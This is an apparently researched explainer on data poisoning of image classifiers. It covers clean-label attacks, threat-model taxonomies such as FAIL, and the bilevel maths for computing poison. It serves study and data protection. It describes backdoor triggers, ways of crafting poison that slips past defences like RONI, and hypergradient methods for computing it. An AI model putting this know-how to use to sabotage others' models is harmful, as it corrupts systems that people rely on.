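# Black-box data poisoning: what attackers know, and why clean-label attacks are harder without access to the model

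## What is a clean-label generalization attack?

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters the examples that a machine-learning model will learn from so that the trained model misbehaves. A clean-label generalization attack is one variety, which researchers have studied mostly on image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories such as "frog" or "truck"). The attacker changes the training pictures too slightly for people to notice and leaves the correct labels in place, aiming to make the classifier do badly on new pictures in general.

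A saboteur could use such an attack to ruin a competitor's product. The owner of a picture collection could also use it before publishing the pictures, so that a company that scrapes them (copies them in bulk by automated means) cannot train a useful model on them. Much of the recent research is meant to help such owners.

### How an image classifier learns

CIFAR-10 is a standard test bed for these attacks. It contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels and is represented as 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, which are the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels. Its label is a whole number from 0 to 9.

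A classifier for this dataset is a function that takes those 3,072 numbers and returns ten probabilities, one per class. In a deep neural network, the function is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers there are, how large they are and how they connect. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the widely used ResNet architectures, describes a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 with about 270,000 adjustable numbers and a 110-layer one with 1.7 million.

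The weights start as random numbers (random initialisation), so the network's first predictions are guesses. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are. With the common cross-entropy loss, the loss for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An optimiser uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. The usual optimiser is stochastic gradient descent, which saves time by computing each gradient on a small random batch of pictures instead of the whole set.

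Whoever trains a network makes many choices. The ResNet recipe for CIFAR-10 uses batches of 128 pictures and 64,000 steps, so each picture is used more than 160 times. The step size starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 twice. The recipe also includes data augmentation, which means changing the pictures randomly during training. It pads each picture by four pixels on every side, cuts out a 32-by-32 square at a random position, and sometimes mirrors it, so one picture can appear in 162 versions (81 positions, mirrored or not).

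A network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly and still fail on others, so developers hold some data back. They fit the weights on the training set and use a separate validation set to pick settings and decide when to stop. The ResNet training procedure set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures for validation. Finally, accuracy on the test set measures generalization, which is how well the classifier does on data it has never seen. The 110-layer ResNet got 6.43% of the test pictures wrong in the best of five runs and 6.61% on average. The runs followed the same procedure, but random initialisation and random batches gave each one different weights, so even someone who knows the complete procedure cannot predict exactly which network it will produce.

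### Four kinds of poisoning

A poisoning attack corrupts what a model learns during training. An evasion attack, also called an adversarial attack, leaves the model unchanged and alters an input to it after training, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between training and deployment in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

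An evasion attack only works if the attacker can modify the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's emails, but it can send its own to people inside an organisation whose filter learns from incoming mail.

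A generalization attack is a poisoning attack meant to lower a model's accuracy on all new data. An integrity attack is meant to change the model's predictions only on inputs the attacker has chosen, or on inputs that carry a particular mark (a trigger). Yuan and Wu (2021) use these terms in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. Computer-security researchers tend to call generalization attacks "availability attacks", and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call them "indiscriminate" in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field.

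Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes or chooses the labels of the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker can change only the pixels. An attacker can pursue each aim with dirty or clean labels, which makes four combinations.

Label flipping is a dirty-label generalization attack. The attacker contributes pictures of frogs labeled "truck" and trucks labeled "cat", and the classifier learns from the wrong labels. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, but may need to supply a large percentage of the training data. Anyone who looks through the pictures can also see that the labels are wrong.

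In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated a dirty-label integrity attack by training a street-sign classifier on poisoned data. The poisoned pictures showed signs with a small added mark, such as a yellow Post-it note, and had false labels. The classifier then classified a stop sign with the note as a speed-limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%, so a customer checking it on a validation set would have found little wrong.

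Shafahi and colleagues showed that an integrity attack does not need false labels. In their main experiment, a network learned to tell dogs from fish. They picked one test picture, say of a fish, as the target. They then imperceptibly altered a picture of a dog until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the fish, and added it to the 1,800 training pictures with its correct label, "dog". To classify the altered picture correctly, the network had to shift its boundary between the classes, which put the target fish on the dog side. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, while overall test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. This setting made the attack easier, because the attacker knew the network and only its last layer was retrained. When every layer was free to change, they used about 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most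 60% of the time.

The remaining combination is the clean-label generalization attack. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added faint noise to every training picture in CIFAR-10 and kept every label. An 18-layer ResNet trained on the original pictures classified 94.77% of clean test pictures correctly. When the same architecture was trained on the noisy pictures, its accuracy was 19.93%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes.

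Yuan and Wu observe that dirty-label attacks are normally easier to produce than clean-label ones, because the labels shape the loss as much as the inputs do. But attackers often can't choose the labels. Vassilev and colleagues cite malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools assign the label. Similarly, human reviewers who label pictures by eye would correct a frog marked "truck". An owner who publishes a labelled collection has a different reason to keep the labels correct, which is that they want honest users to be able to rely on them.

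### How much change, and to how much of the data

The pictures must still look normal, so researchers limit how much each colour value can change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), and is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The 255 is there because colour values from 0 to 255 are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of the original steps.

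If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 64, the attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 56 to 72. Each value can move by about 3% of the full range in either direction. This cap, called a bound on the L-infinity norm, applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values in the picture at once, each in its own direction. Each change is small, but the attacker can arrange them into a pattern.

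Huang and colleagues treat 8/255 as imperceptible, based on earlier research on adversarial examples. Budgets on other datasets can be much larger. Yuan and Wu allow 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but 0.1 (about 25/255) on photographs from the larger ImageNet collection. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allow 0.3 (about 76/255), which is hard to call slight.

Accuracy figures for these attacks mean little without the poisoning rate, which is the share of the victim's training data that the attacker controls. This rate varies enormously between experiments. The dog-and-fish attack used one poisoned picture among 1,801, a rate below 0.1%. The drop to 19.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 came at a rate of 100%, so the network had no clean pictures to learn from. *When Priors Backfire* (2026), a study of how well such data work against pretrained models, describes perturbing the entire training set as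 the standard setting in this line of research, but adds that in practice owners may protect only part of the data.

### Who the attacker is

The obvious attacker is a saboteur who slips bad data into someone else's training set. Cinà and colleagues recount how a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to poison Google's image search. According to Vassilev and colleagues, even an adversary with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

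However, a generalization attack is hard to hide because it lowers accuracy, which developers check first. A victim who has some clean pictures to test on will notice the drop and probably look for the cause, whereas an integrity attack can go unnoticed in a model that passes all its tests.

The data owner has no such worry, because if a scraper trains a model on the owner's pictures, finds it useless and throws it away, the owner has succeeded. Yuan and Wu mention healthcare and music-streaming services, which hold private or copyrighted material and may not want it used to train a surveillance model or a music generator. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists personal privacy and intellectual property among the main motives, and distinguishes this work from ordinary availability poisoning mainly by its protective intent. Some researchers also reverse the usual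 names, as in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where the owner is the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system is the "adversary". Most of the poisoning literature still calls the owner the attacker and the scraper's classifier the victim model, but the optimisation problem is the same under either set of names.

Before publication, owners can alter all of their own files in a coordinated way, which is why Yuan and Wu poison the whole training set by default. This assumption is generous, because a scraper may mix the owner's pictures with others from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues more cautiously assume that the owner can change only their own portion of the data, has no access to the full training set, cannot interfere with training, and cannot revise the pictures once they are published. Zhang and colleagues add that owners can rarely inspect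 the service that will process their files.

The owner has a lot of control over the data but no information about the model. The scraper might be a company or a student, and might train a model next week or in three years, possibly with an architecture that nobody has invented yet. Attacks are called white-box, gray-box or black-box depending on whether the attacker knows everything, something or almost nothing about the victim's system, so the owner's attack is black-box. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) write in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* that nobody can predict which model an unauthorised user will employ, so the perturbations have to work against any model.

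The natural way to design the poison is to use gradients with respect to the pixels of the training pictures instead of the model's weights. These gradients measure how much worse the finished classifier would do on new pictures if a pixel's value increased slightly. Computing them requires the finished classifier, or at least a good idea of how its training will go. But when the owner publishes the pictures, the scraper has not yet chosen an architecture, drawn random weights or started training. In 2021, Yuan and Wu called the efficient computation of a black-box, clean-label generalization attack on deep networks an open problem, and offered their Neural Tangent Generalization Attack as the first solution.

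## How are attackers classified by what they know?

Researchers disagree on what "black-box" means, and whether Yuan and Wu were first depends partly on the definition. For example, an archive might slightly alter its 50,000 labelled photographs before publishing them. It would know every picture and label, but nothing about the network that a scraper will train on them. Yuan and Wu would call the archive a black-box attacker, because it cannot see the model. The definitions in the NIST taxonomy arguably make it a gray-box attacker, because it can see the training data.

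Several groups have tried to define these labels by listing what an attacker might know. Their lists overlap substantially, but none quite fits the archive.

### Knowledge and capability

Vassilev and colleagues separate what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. They list six capabilities, five of which are actions an attacker could take: inserting or modifying training data, changing the model's parameters directly, altering inputs after deployment, editing the learning algorithm's source code, and querying the model (sending it inputs and reading its predictions). The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that applies to clean-label attackers.

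Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers into the usual three grades of knowledge, white-box, gray-box and black-box. White-box attackers have full knowledge, which covers the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings the developer picks before training, such as the step size), and may extend to the victim's defences. They admit that these are very strong assumptions, and say the main reason to study such attackers is to test a system against the worst case. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. Black-box attackers may still be able to query the model.

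Knowledge and capability do not always go together. The retailer who emails people inside an organisation controls some of the spam filter's training data without knowing anything about the filter. An engineer may be allowed to read the filter's code but be unable to add emails to its training set.

Query access is hard to classify by what the attacker knows, because attackers use queries to learn more. In an evasion attack, even an attacker who starts out knowing nothing about the model can send altered inputs to the finished model and work out from its answers which alterations fool it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

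Someone who poisons a training set usually cannot query the model, because it does not exist yet. But operators of industrial plants, for example, often retrain their cyberattack detectors on data collected while the plant runs, so an attacker could in principle query the current detector while preparing poison for the next one. The archive cannot query an earlier model in this way, because it does not know who will scrape it.

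### Knowledge as a list of four items

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe the attacker's knowledge as a list, κ = (D, X, f, w):

- D is the training data.
- X is the set of features, meaning the measurements that the model receives as input. For photographs these are normally the pixel values.
- f is the learning algorithm, together with the objective that it minimises during training.
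- w is the parameters that the model has after training. In a neural network these are the weights.

Demontis and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the training data D, the feature set X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. Their black-box attacker knows only X and cannot query the model, which they regard as the most realistic case. This attacker collects a substitute dataset, ideally from the same source as the victim's, trains a surrogate model on it, and designs the poison against the surrogate in the hope that it transfers to the victim model. Demontis and colleagues write this attacker's knowledge as κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where a hat marks a substitute for something the attacker does not have.

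The notation also shows where knowledge enters the attacker's calculation. Given an example x with label y, the attacker looks for the altered example x′ that solves

maximise A(x′, y, κ) over all x′ in Φ(x).

Here A measures how well the attack works. In a generalization attack, it could be the trained classifier's loss on clean images. Φ(x) is the set of altered examples the attacker may use, which for images means those within the perturbation budget.

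Only κ represents what the attacker knows, and only Φ(x) represents how the attacker can change the example x. An attacker who loses knowledge can therefore still make all the same changes to the image, but is worse at estimating which one would do the most damage.

These definitions differ from NIST's. Vassilev and colleagues say that gray-box attackers commonly know the features and have data from the same distribution as the training data (other examples of the same kind). This description fits the attacker that Demontis and colleagues call black-box, and Vassilev and colleagues cite their work as an example of gray-box poisoning by transfer.

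### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) had already complained about mismatches like this in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. They compare two earlier papers on black-box attackers. In one, the attacker knows all the features the model uses, and in the other, the attacker has only the raw data from which the victim computes its features.

They also point out that real systems are often partly secret. A commercial malware detector might have a publicly known architecture but learn from private data collected on customers' computers. Some of its features might be easy to guess, such as the system calls a program makes (its requests to the operating system), while others might be undisclosed, such as a reputation score for each program. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't specify which of these details an attacker with partial knowledge has.

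Their alternative describes attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL, and comes with a questionnaire for researchers who want to simulate a weaker attacker.

| Dimension | What it covers | Questions to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | The features that the attacker can read | Which features could the victim keep secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? |
| Algorithms | The learning algorithm that the attacker uses to design the poison | Does the attacker know the type of algorithm? Are the training algorithm and the parameters secret? |
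| Instances | The labelled training examples that the attacker has | Does the attacker know all of the training set, or part of it? Are the known examples enough to train a robust classifier? |
| Leverage | The features that the attacker can modify | Which features are these? What side effects do the changes have? |

Each kind of missing knowledge hurts the attacker differently. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's algorithm has to design the poison for some other kind of model and rely on transfer. If the attacker lacks the victim's training examples, the surrogate model may have weaknesses that the victim model doesn't. Poison that exploits those weaknesses looks effective in the attacker's own tests but works less well against the victim model, so the attacker overestimates the attack.

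When an attacker has limited leverage, the features they cannot change may cancel out the effect of those they can. Changing one feature can also change others. For example, someone who posts tweets to shift the word counts that a model uses will also raise the number of tweets, which the model may use too.

Leverage is a form of control, so the FAIL model combines knowledge and control, which NIST treats separately. The model's four dimensions don't cover every form of control. Suciu and colleagues treat the maximum number of poisoned examples as a separate "budget" constraint, and they assume that the attacker cannot choose labels.

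They also use the model to audit published attacks, checking for each dimension whether the researchers stated the attacker's limits and whether they tested the attack under those limits. For example, the stated threat model of a well-known evasion attack by Carlini and a colleague requires complete knowledge of the classifier and its parameters, so Algorithms gets a "yes" on the first question. Instances is irrelevant because the attack does not use the training set. Features is marked "omitted" because the threat model does not specify what the attacker knows about them. Algorithms also gets a "yes" on the second question, because the researchers tried the attack on models whose parameters the attacker did not know.

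An attack whose stated threat model assumes full knowledge can therefore still succeed in a test where the attacker lacks it. Much of the disagreement about black-box poisoning comes from this.

Suciu and colleagues also use the term "black-box access" confusingly. When explaining the questions about algorithms, they describe it as the case where the information is public. This is either a slip or shorthand for an attacker who has only public information.

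In this scheme, the archive can read every feature, because the features are pixels, and it has every training example, as long as the scraper uses nothing else. It can change every pixel, though only slightly. But it knows nothing about the algorithm. So for this kind of attack, the Algorithms dimension needs splitting up, and the other three can mostly stay as they are.

### The final weights do not exist yet

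Evasion and poisoning differ in what an attacker would have to do to learn the model's weights. By the time of an evasion attack, the weights are already stored in a file that an attacker could steal or download.

A poisoner works earlier. Write P for the changes that the attacker makes to the training data, and s for all the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. Then

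w = Train(f, D + P, s).

The weights depend on P, which the attacker is still choosing, and on s, which nobody has drawn yet, so to know them the attacker would have to predict the outcome of the victim's training. Yuan and Wu describe the white-box assumption as one where the attacker can know the architecture and the exact trained weights in advance, and they object that it does not hold for owners who release data to the public.

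It is sometimes reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the model. The victim may take a public network and retrain only its last layer, so nearly all of the final weights are already public. Shafahi and colleagues relied on this in their dog-and-fish experiment. Their attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. They justify this by noting that developers often reuse standard networks, such as a ResNet trained on ImageNet, to extract features from images.

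Regularised logistic regression, a simple linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, has a single best solution, so anyone who knows D, X and f can compute w for any choice of P. An attacker who could edit the victim's source code might even control s. Vassilev and colleagues mention that such an attacker could modify the random number generator.

None of this helps against a deep network that someone else trains from scratch. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), a clean-label integrity attack on such networks, compares the poisoner to a developer who uses similar mathematics to tune a network's settings. The developer runs both the tuning and the training, while the poisoner designs the data but never sees the initial weights or batch order used in training.

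"White-box" is an odd term for a poisoning attack on a deep network. It tends to mean that the attacker trained or obtained a network, then designed the poison as if the victim would end up with that same network. Yuan and Wu write that earlier studies simplified the problem by assuming that the final weights are known and fixed. "White-box" describes this step in the calculation and does not necessarily mean that the attacker has any information about a real victim.

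### A combined checklist

Merging the schemes, and splitting up the Algorithms dimension, gives six questions about what the attacker knows or can find out:

- Architecture: does the attacker know the plan of the victim's network, or at least its general type?
- Final weights: can the attacker predict any of them, for instance because the victim reuses public layers?
- Optimiser and training procedure: does the attacker know the loss, the step sizes, the initialisation, the batching, the data augmentation and any defences?
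- Training data: does the attacker have all of it, part of it, or only similar data from elsewhere?
- Features: does the attacker know what the model takes as input? With photographs the answer is nearly always yes.
- Query access: can the attacker question the model, or an earlier version of it?

The training procedure is listed separately because an attacker can easily know the architecture without knowing how the model is trained. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a security system that classifies pictures of luggage to let one particular bag through. This attacker knows the architecture but not the initial weights, the random batches or the augmentation. The attacker also doesn't need exact knowledge of the full training set, only the pictures to be altered and the weights of some trained network.

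Defences are part of how the victim trains, and knowing about them can change the attack. For example, RONI ("reject on negative impact") measures how much each suspicious training example lowers the model's accuracy and discards the worst ones. Suciu and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around it by crafting examples that do little harm individually and work only together.

In a generalization attack, an attacker who knows the training data can use it to estimate the attack's effect as well as to choose which pictures to alter. Yuan and Wu set aside a random 15% of the labelled pictures, poison the remaining 85%, and use the 15% to estimate how badly a classifier trained on the poisoned pictures would do on clean ones. This is easy for an owner with a large labelled collection, but an outsider who has slipped a few hundred pictures into someone else's dataset would first have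 to find suitable clean pictures.

What attackers control should be listed separately from what they know. The main factors are the share of the training data they can poison (the poisoning rate), whether they can choose labels, and how much they can change each example (the perturbation budget). Attackers with similar knowledge can differ enormously in control. Geiping and colleagues usually let the attacker alter less than 1% of the training images, while Yuan and Wu let the attacker alter all of them by default.

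Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) also assume that the attacker fully controls the training data in *Learning to Confuse*, which introduced the DeepConfuse attack. They argue that this is realistic for an organisation that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it.

An attacker may know only that the victim trains in batches, or may also have some control over what goes into them. Suciu and colleagues assumed some control when they attacked an image classifier using batches of 32 pictures, with 4, 16 or 32 poisoned pictures in each batch. Shafahi and colleagues criticised this assumption as possibly unrealistic and designed their own attack to work without it.

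The two lists are linked in the archive's case. If the scraper trains only on the archive's pictures, the archive controls the whole training set and therefore knows it. If the scraper adds pictures from elsewhere, the poisoning rate falls and the archive no longer knows the whole training set. An experiment that lowers the poisoning rate but still lets the attacker design poison with full knowledge of the training data would give the attacker an unrealistic advantage.

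### One label, several attackers

The checklist lets readers compare how researchers use the labels. Some rows below give general definitions, and others describe particular attacks. "Not used" means the attack works without queries.

| Source | Label | What the attacker knows of the model | What the attacker knows of the training data | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vassilev and colleagues, definition | Black-box | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Possible |
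| Demontis and colleagues, definition | Black-box | Only the features | Unknown, so the attacker collects similar data | Not allowed |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong, definition | Black-box | Nothing | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| Yuan and Wu, main tests | Black-box | Nothing | All of it, by default | Not used |
| Yuan and Wu, easier tests | Gray-box | Architecture, but not weights | All of it, by default | Not used |
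| Geiping and colleagues | Gray-box | Architecture, but not initialisation, batching or augmentation | The pictures to be altered; the rest need not be known exactly | Not used |
| Shafahi and colleagues | White-box, according to *MetaPoison* | Architecture and weights | Unknown | Not used |

The four black-box rows cannot be ranked from strict to lenient. Demontis and colleagues forbid queries, which NIST allows. They also deny the attacker the victim's data, while Yuan and Wu give the attacker all of it. An attack that succeeds under one definition might be useless to an attacker who fits another.

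The attack by Shafahi and colleagues shows that sources apply these labels differently. *MetaPoison* describes the attack's setting as white-box because the attacker knows the weights of the network that the victim starts from. However, Vassilev and colleagues give, as one example of gray-box, an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

The label also doesn't show how many things a test changes at once. In their gray-box tests, Yuan and Wu trained victim models with the same architectures as the surrogates used by two rival attacks, and with the mean squared error as the loss. They note that this favoured the rivals, whose surrogates resembled the victims more closely than Yuan and Wu's did. For the black-box tests, they swapped architectures and added three more networks, which they trained with the cross-entropy loss. For two of these, an 18-layer ResNet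 and a 121-layer DenseNet, they also used data augmentation and a step-size schedule.

This is a sensible way to simulate a scraper whose training setup is unknown. But when the architecture, loss and training procedure all change together, the results cannot show which missing piece of knowledge weakened the attack most.

### Designed for black-box conditions, or tested in them?

Researchers who share a definition can still disagree about whether an attack meets it, most clearly in the case of DeepConfuse. Feng and colleagues designed their noise against what they call an "imaginary" victim classifier, then trained other models on the poisoned data. On handwritten digits, they tried larger and smaller networks and two classifiers that are not neural networks, a random forest and a support vector machine. On CIFAR-10, they tried several standard architectures. They reported that the noise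 transferred well.

Yuan and Wu nevertheless class DeepConfuse as white-box. In a footnote they acknowledge the black-box experiments, but say that the attack is not explicitly designed to cope with the victim's unknown weights. They classify attacks by how the attacker produced the noise, so success on unfamiliar models does not make an attack black-box.

Tests cover only a few models, and noise made with one surrogate might transfer to those models by luck. The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack uses a surrogate that approximates the average behaviour of infinitely many very wide networks with random initial weights. If that approximation is good, there is some reason to expect the poison to work on untested networks.

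However, Yuan and Wu define a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and exact weights, and Feng and colleagues' attacker knew neither for the models in the transfer tests. DeepConfuse also makes some provision for unknown weights. Its algorithm restarts the imaginary classifier from new random weights in each of 500 rounds, which should discourage noise that works on only one set of weights. Yuan and Wu's design is more thorough, but the difference looks like one of degree. The main evidence that their poison transfers is also a set of tests on a handful of networks.

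Those tests suggest that DeepConfuse, supposedly a white-box attack, does not need access to the model it attacks. In Yuan and Wu's experiments, an 18-layer ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures reached 91.92% accuracy. DeepConfuse reduced that to 41.10%, although it was not designed for that model. Yuan and Wu's own Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, which was designed for black-box conditions, reduced it to 33.29% at its best setting. Hapuarachchi and Xiong later found the opposite order on a pretrained 50-layer ResNet, with 40.21% accuracy under DeepConfuse and 55.32% under the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, so the black-box design did not guarantee a better result. That comparison covers one network and one dataset, and they warn that such rankings depend heavily on both.

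Hapuarachchi and Xiong agree with Yuan and Wu on the label. They arrange black-box attacks in a tree that separates test-time attacks from data poisoning, generalization attacks from integrity attacks, and clean labels from dirty ones. Under integrity attacks, they mention some backdoor attacks (those that use a trigger) and label noise. Their example of a dirty-label generalization attack is the "poisonous label attack". They place the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack under clean-label generalization attacks and conclude that it filled a gap.

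Whether there was a gap in earlier work depends on which attacks count. Yuan and Wu exclude DeepConfuse and other clean-label generalization attacks because these use "pre-determined models" to generate the noise. But their Neural Tangent Generalization Attack also starts from a model that the attacker picks. They used two versions, one based on five-layer fully connected networks and one based on convolutional networks, the type usually used for images. The attack's surrogate represents a much larger family of networks than an ordinary surrogate does, which is an advantage, but the attacker still has to choose the family before seeing the victim model.

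Hapuarachchi and Xiong also write that MetaPoison and the attack by Shafahi and colleagues "cannot be considered as black-box attacks". This is fair for the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, because their attacker knows the model's weights. MetaPoison is much harder to classify, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong give no separate argument for it.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues designed the poison on 24 networks at different stages of training, and regularly restarted them with new random weights because the attacker doesn't know the victim's initial weights. They also tested it on models with unfamiliar architectures, and on models that Google's commercial AutoML service trained without revealing its methods. MetaPoison could therefore be called black-box by either criterion. The best argument against calling it that is that the attacker still picks the surrogate architecture, but this argument would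 also apply to the Neural Tangent Generalization Attack.

Yuan and Wu's claim to be first depends on excluding DeepConfuse, but not MetaPoison, which is an integrity attack and so falls outside a claim about generalization attacks. If a black-box attack is one that works in black-box tests, then Feng and colleagues' DeepConfuse was a clean-label example in 2019, two years before Yuan and Wu's attack. Yuan and Wu could still claim that theirs is much faster, since they report about 5 hours to poison CIFAR-10, compared with 5 to 7 days for DeepConfuse. If a black-box attack must instead be designed for attackers who don't know the victim model, Yuan and Wu have a reasonable claim to be first, provided that restarting one surrogate from random weights does not count as such a design.

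Neither attack in its standard form qualifies under Demontis and colleagues' definition, or arguably under NIST's, because both attackers start with the victim's training data. A claim that holds under all these definitions is that Yuan and Wu's was the first clean-label generalization attack on deep networks that uses a surrogate built to represent a whole class of them and assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model but has the entire training set.

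## Why are these attacks hard to compute even with full knowledge?

Suppose the archive knew everything about the scraper's plans, including the architecture, the step sizes, the random initial weights and the order of the batches. It would still have to find the slight changes to its 50,000 photographs that do the most damage. If the photographs are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, that means choosing about 154 million colour values. The archive could test each set of changes by training a network on the altered photographs and measuring its accuracy on other photographs, but each test would require a full training run.

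Trial and error won't work at this scale, so the archive needs the gradient of the finished classifier's loss with respect to every colour value. This gradient is hard to compute because the colour values affect the finished classifier only through the entire training process.

### One optimisation inside another

Yuan and Wu write the attack as a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation. For a clean-label attack, the problem is:

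maximise V(w⋆) over P, with every entry of P between −ε and ε,

where w⋆ is the w that minimises T(w, P).

- P is the list of perturbations, with one number for each colour value in each training picture.
- ε is the perturbation budget.
- w is any list of weights that the network could have, and w⋆ is the list it has after training.
- T(w, P) is the training loss, meaning the network's total loss on the altered training pictures with their correct labels, plus any penalty on large weights.
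- V(w) is the validation loss, meaning the network's total loss on clean pictures held back from training.

The attacker solves the outer problem, which is the maximisation, and the victim solves the inner one by training. P does not appear directly in the validation loss V, so altering the training pictures changes V only by changing the trained weights w⋆. An evasion attacker has no inner problem because the weights are already fixed.

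Yuan and Wu's general version also includes Q, the changes to the labels. A clean-label attacker must set Q to zero. If the attacker controls only some of the pictures, the entries of P for the others must also be zero.

### An example with one weight

Ridge regression is a simple method that fits a line to data while penalising large weights. Take a victim who predicts a label y from an input x as w times x, and who has two training points, (1, 1) and (2, 2). A weight of 1 would fit both perfectly. With a penalty of 1 on the squared weight, the training loss is

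T(w) = (w − 1)² + (2w − 2)² + w².

Its slope is 12w − 10, which is zero at w⋆ = 5/6, or about 0.833.

Now let the attacker change the second input while its label stays at 2. For any input x, training gives

w⋆ = (1 + 2x) / (2 + x²).

Moving x from 2 to 2.1 lowers w⋆ to about 0.811. If the validation set is the clean point (1, 1), the squared error there rises from about 0.028 to 0.036.

The attacker could have predicted this without retraining. At x = 2, the derivative of w⋆ with respect to x is −8/36, or about −0.222, so increasing x by 0.1 should lower the weight by about 0.022, and it does. The derivative of the validation error with respect to w is 2(w⋆ − 1), or about −0.333. Multiplying the two derivatives gives 0.074, which predicts that the error will rise by 0.0074, close to the actual rise of 0.0079.

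That product is the hypergradient, the derivative of the trained model's loss on clean data with respect to the training data. Its sign matters as much as its size, because lowering x to 1.9 would have improved the victim's model.

### The hypergradient in general

The example was easy because there is a formula for w⋆. Neural networks have no such formula, and neither does logistic regression, but the chain rule still applies:

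dV/dP = (dw⋆/dP)ᵀ ∇V(w⋆).

Here ∇V(w⋆) lists how fast the validation loss would rise with each weight, which is an ordinary gradient and cheap to compute. The hard part is dw⋆/dP, a table of how much each trained weight would change if the attacker nudged each colour value. (The raised T means that rows and columns swap places.)

Implicit differentiation gives this table without a formula for w⋆. At a minimum of the training loss, its slope with respect to every weight is zero. If the attacker changes P slightly and the victim retrains, the slopes must be zero again at the new minimum, so the effect of changing P and the effect of changing the weights must cancel:

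M + H (dw⋆/dP) = 0.

M records how the slope for each weight changes when a colour value changes. H, the Hessian, records how the slope for each weight changes when any of the weights changes. Both contain second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for dw⋆/dP and substituting it into the chain rule gives

dV/dP = −Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇V(w⋆),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Demontis and colleagues derive the same expression, with an extra term for cases where the poison affects the validation loss directly.

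In the ridge example, H is 12 and M is 8/3, so dw⋆/dx is −(8/3)/12, which is again −0.222. Where the training loss curves steeply, the Hessian H is large, so its inverse is small and the poison barely moves the weights.

An attacker can train the model, compute the hypergradient, shift the inputs in the direction that raises the validation loss, cut back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeat. Even in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker retrains the model from scratch after every update to the poison. Demontis and colleagues typically needed about a hundred updates per poisoned example.

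### Where the method works

The derivation assumes that the zero-slope condition identifies the weights the victim will end up with. This is true when the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with a single lowest point, as in ridge regression and regularised logistic regression. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, prove that a penalty of λ times the squared weights makes the loss curve upwards by at least 2λ in every direction. The loss therefore has exactly one minimum, H always has an inverse, and the attacker can replace the victim's training problem with the zero-slope condition without changing the solution.

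Support vector machines are also convex. They separate two classes with a boundary that depends only on the support vectors, which are mostly the training points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. In Demontis and colleagues' formula, the attacker inverts a matrix that covers only these points. Under this formula, a poisoned point that is not a support vector has a hypergradient of zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow.

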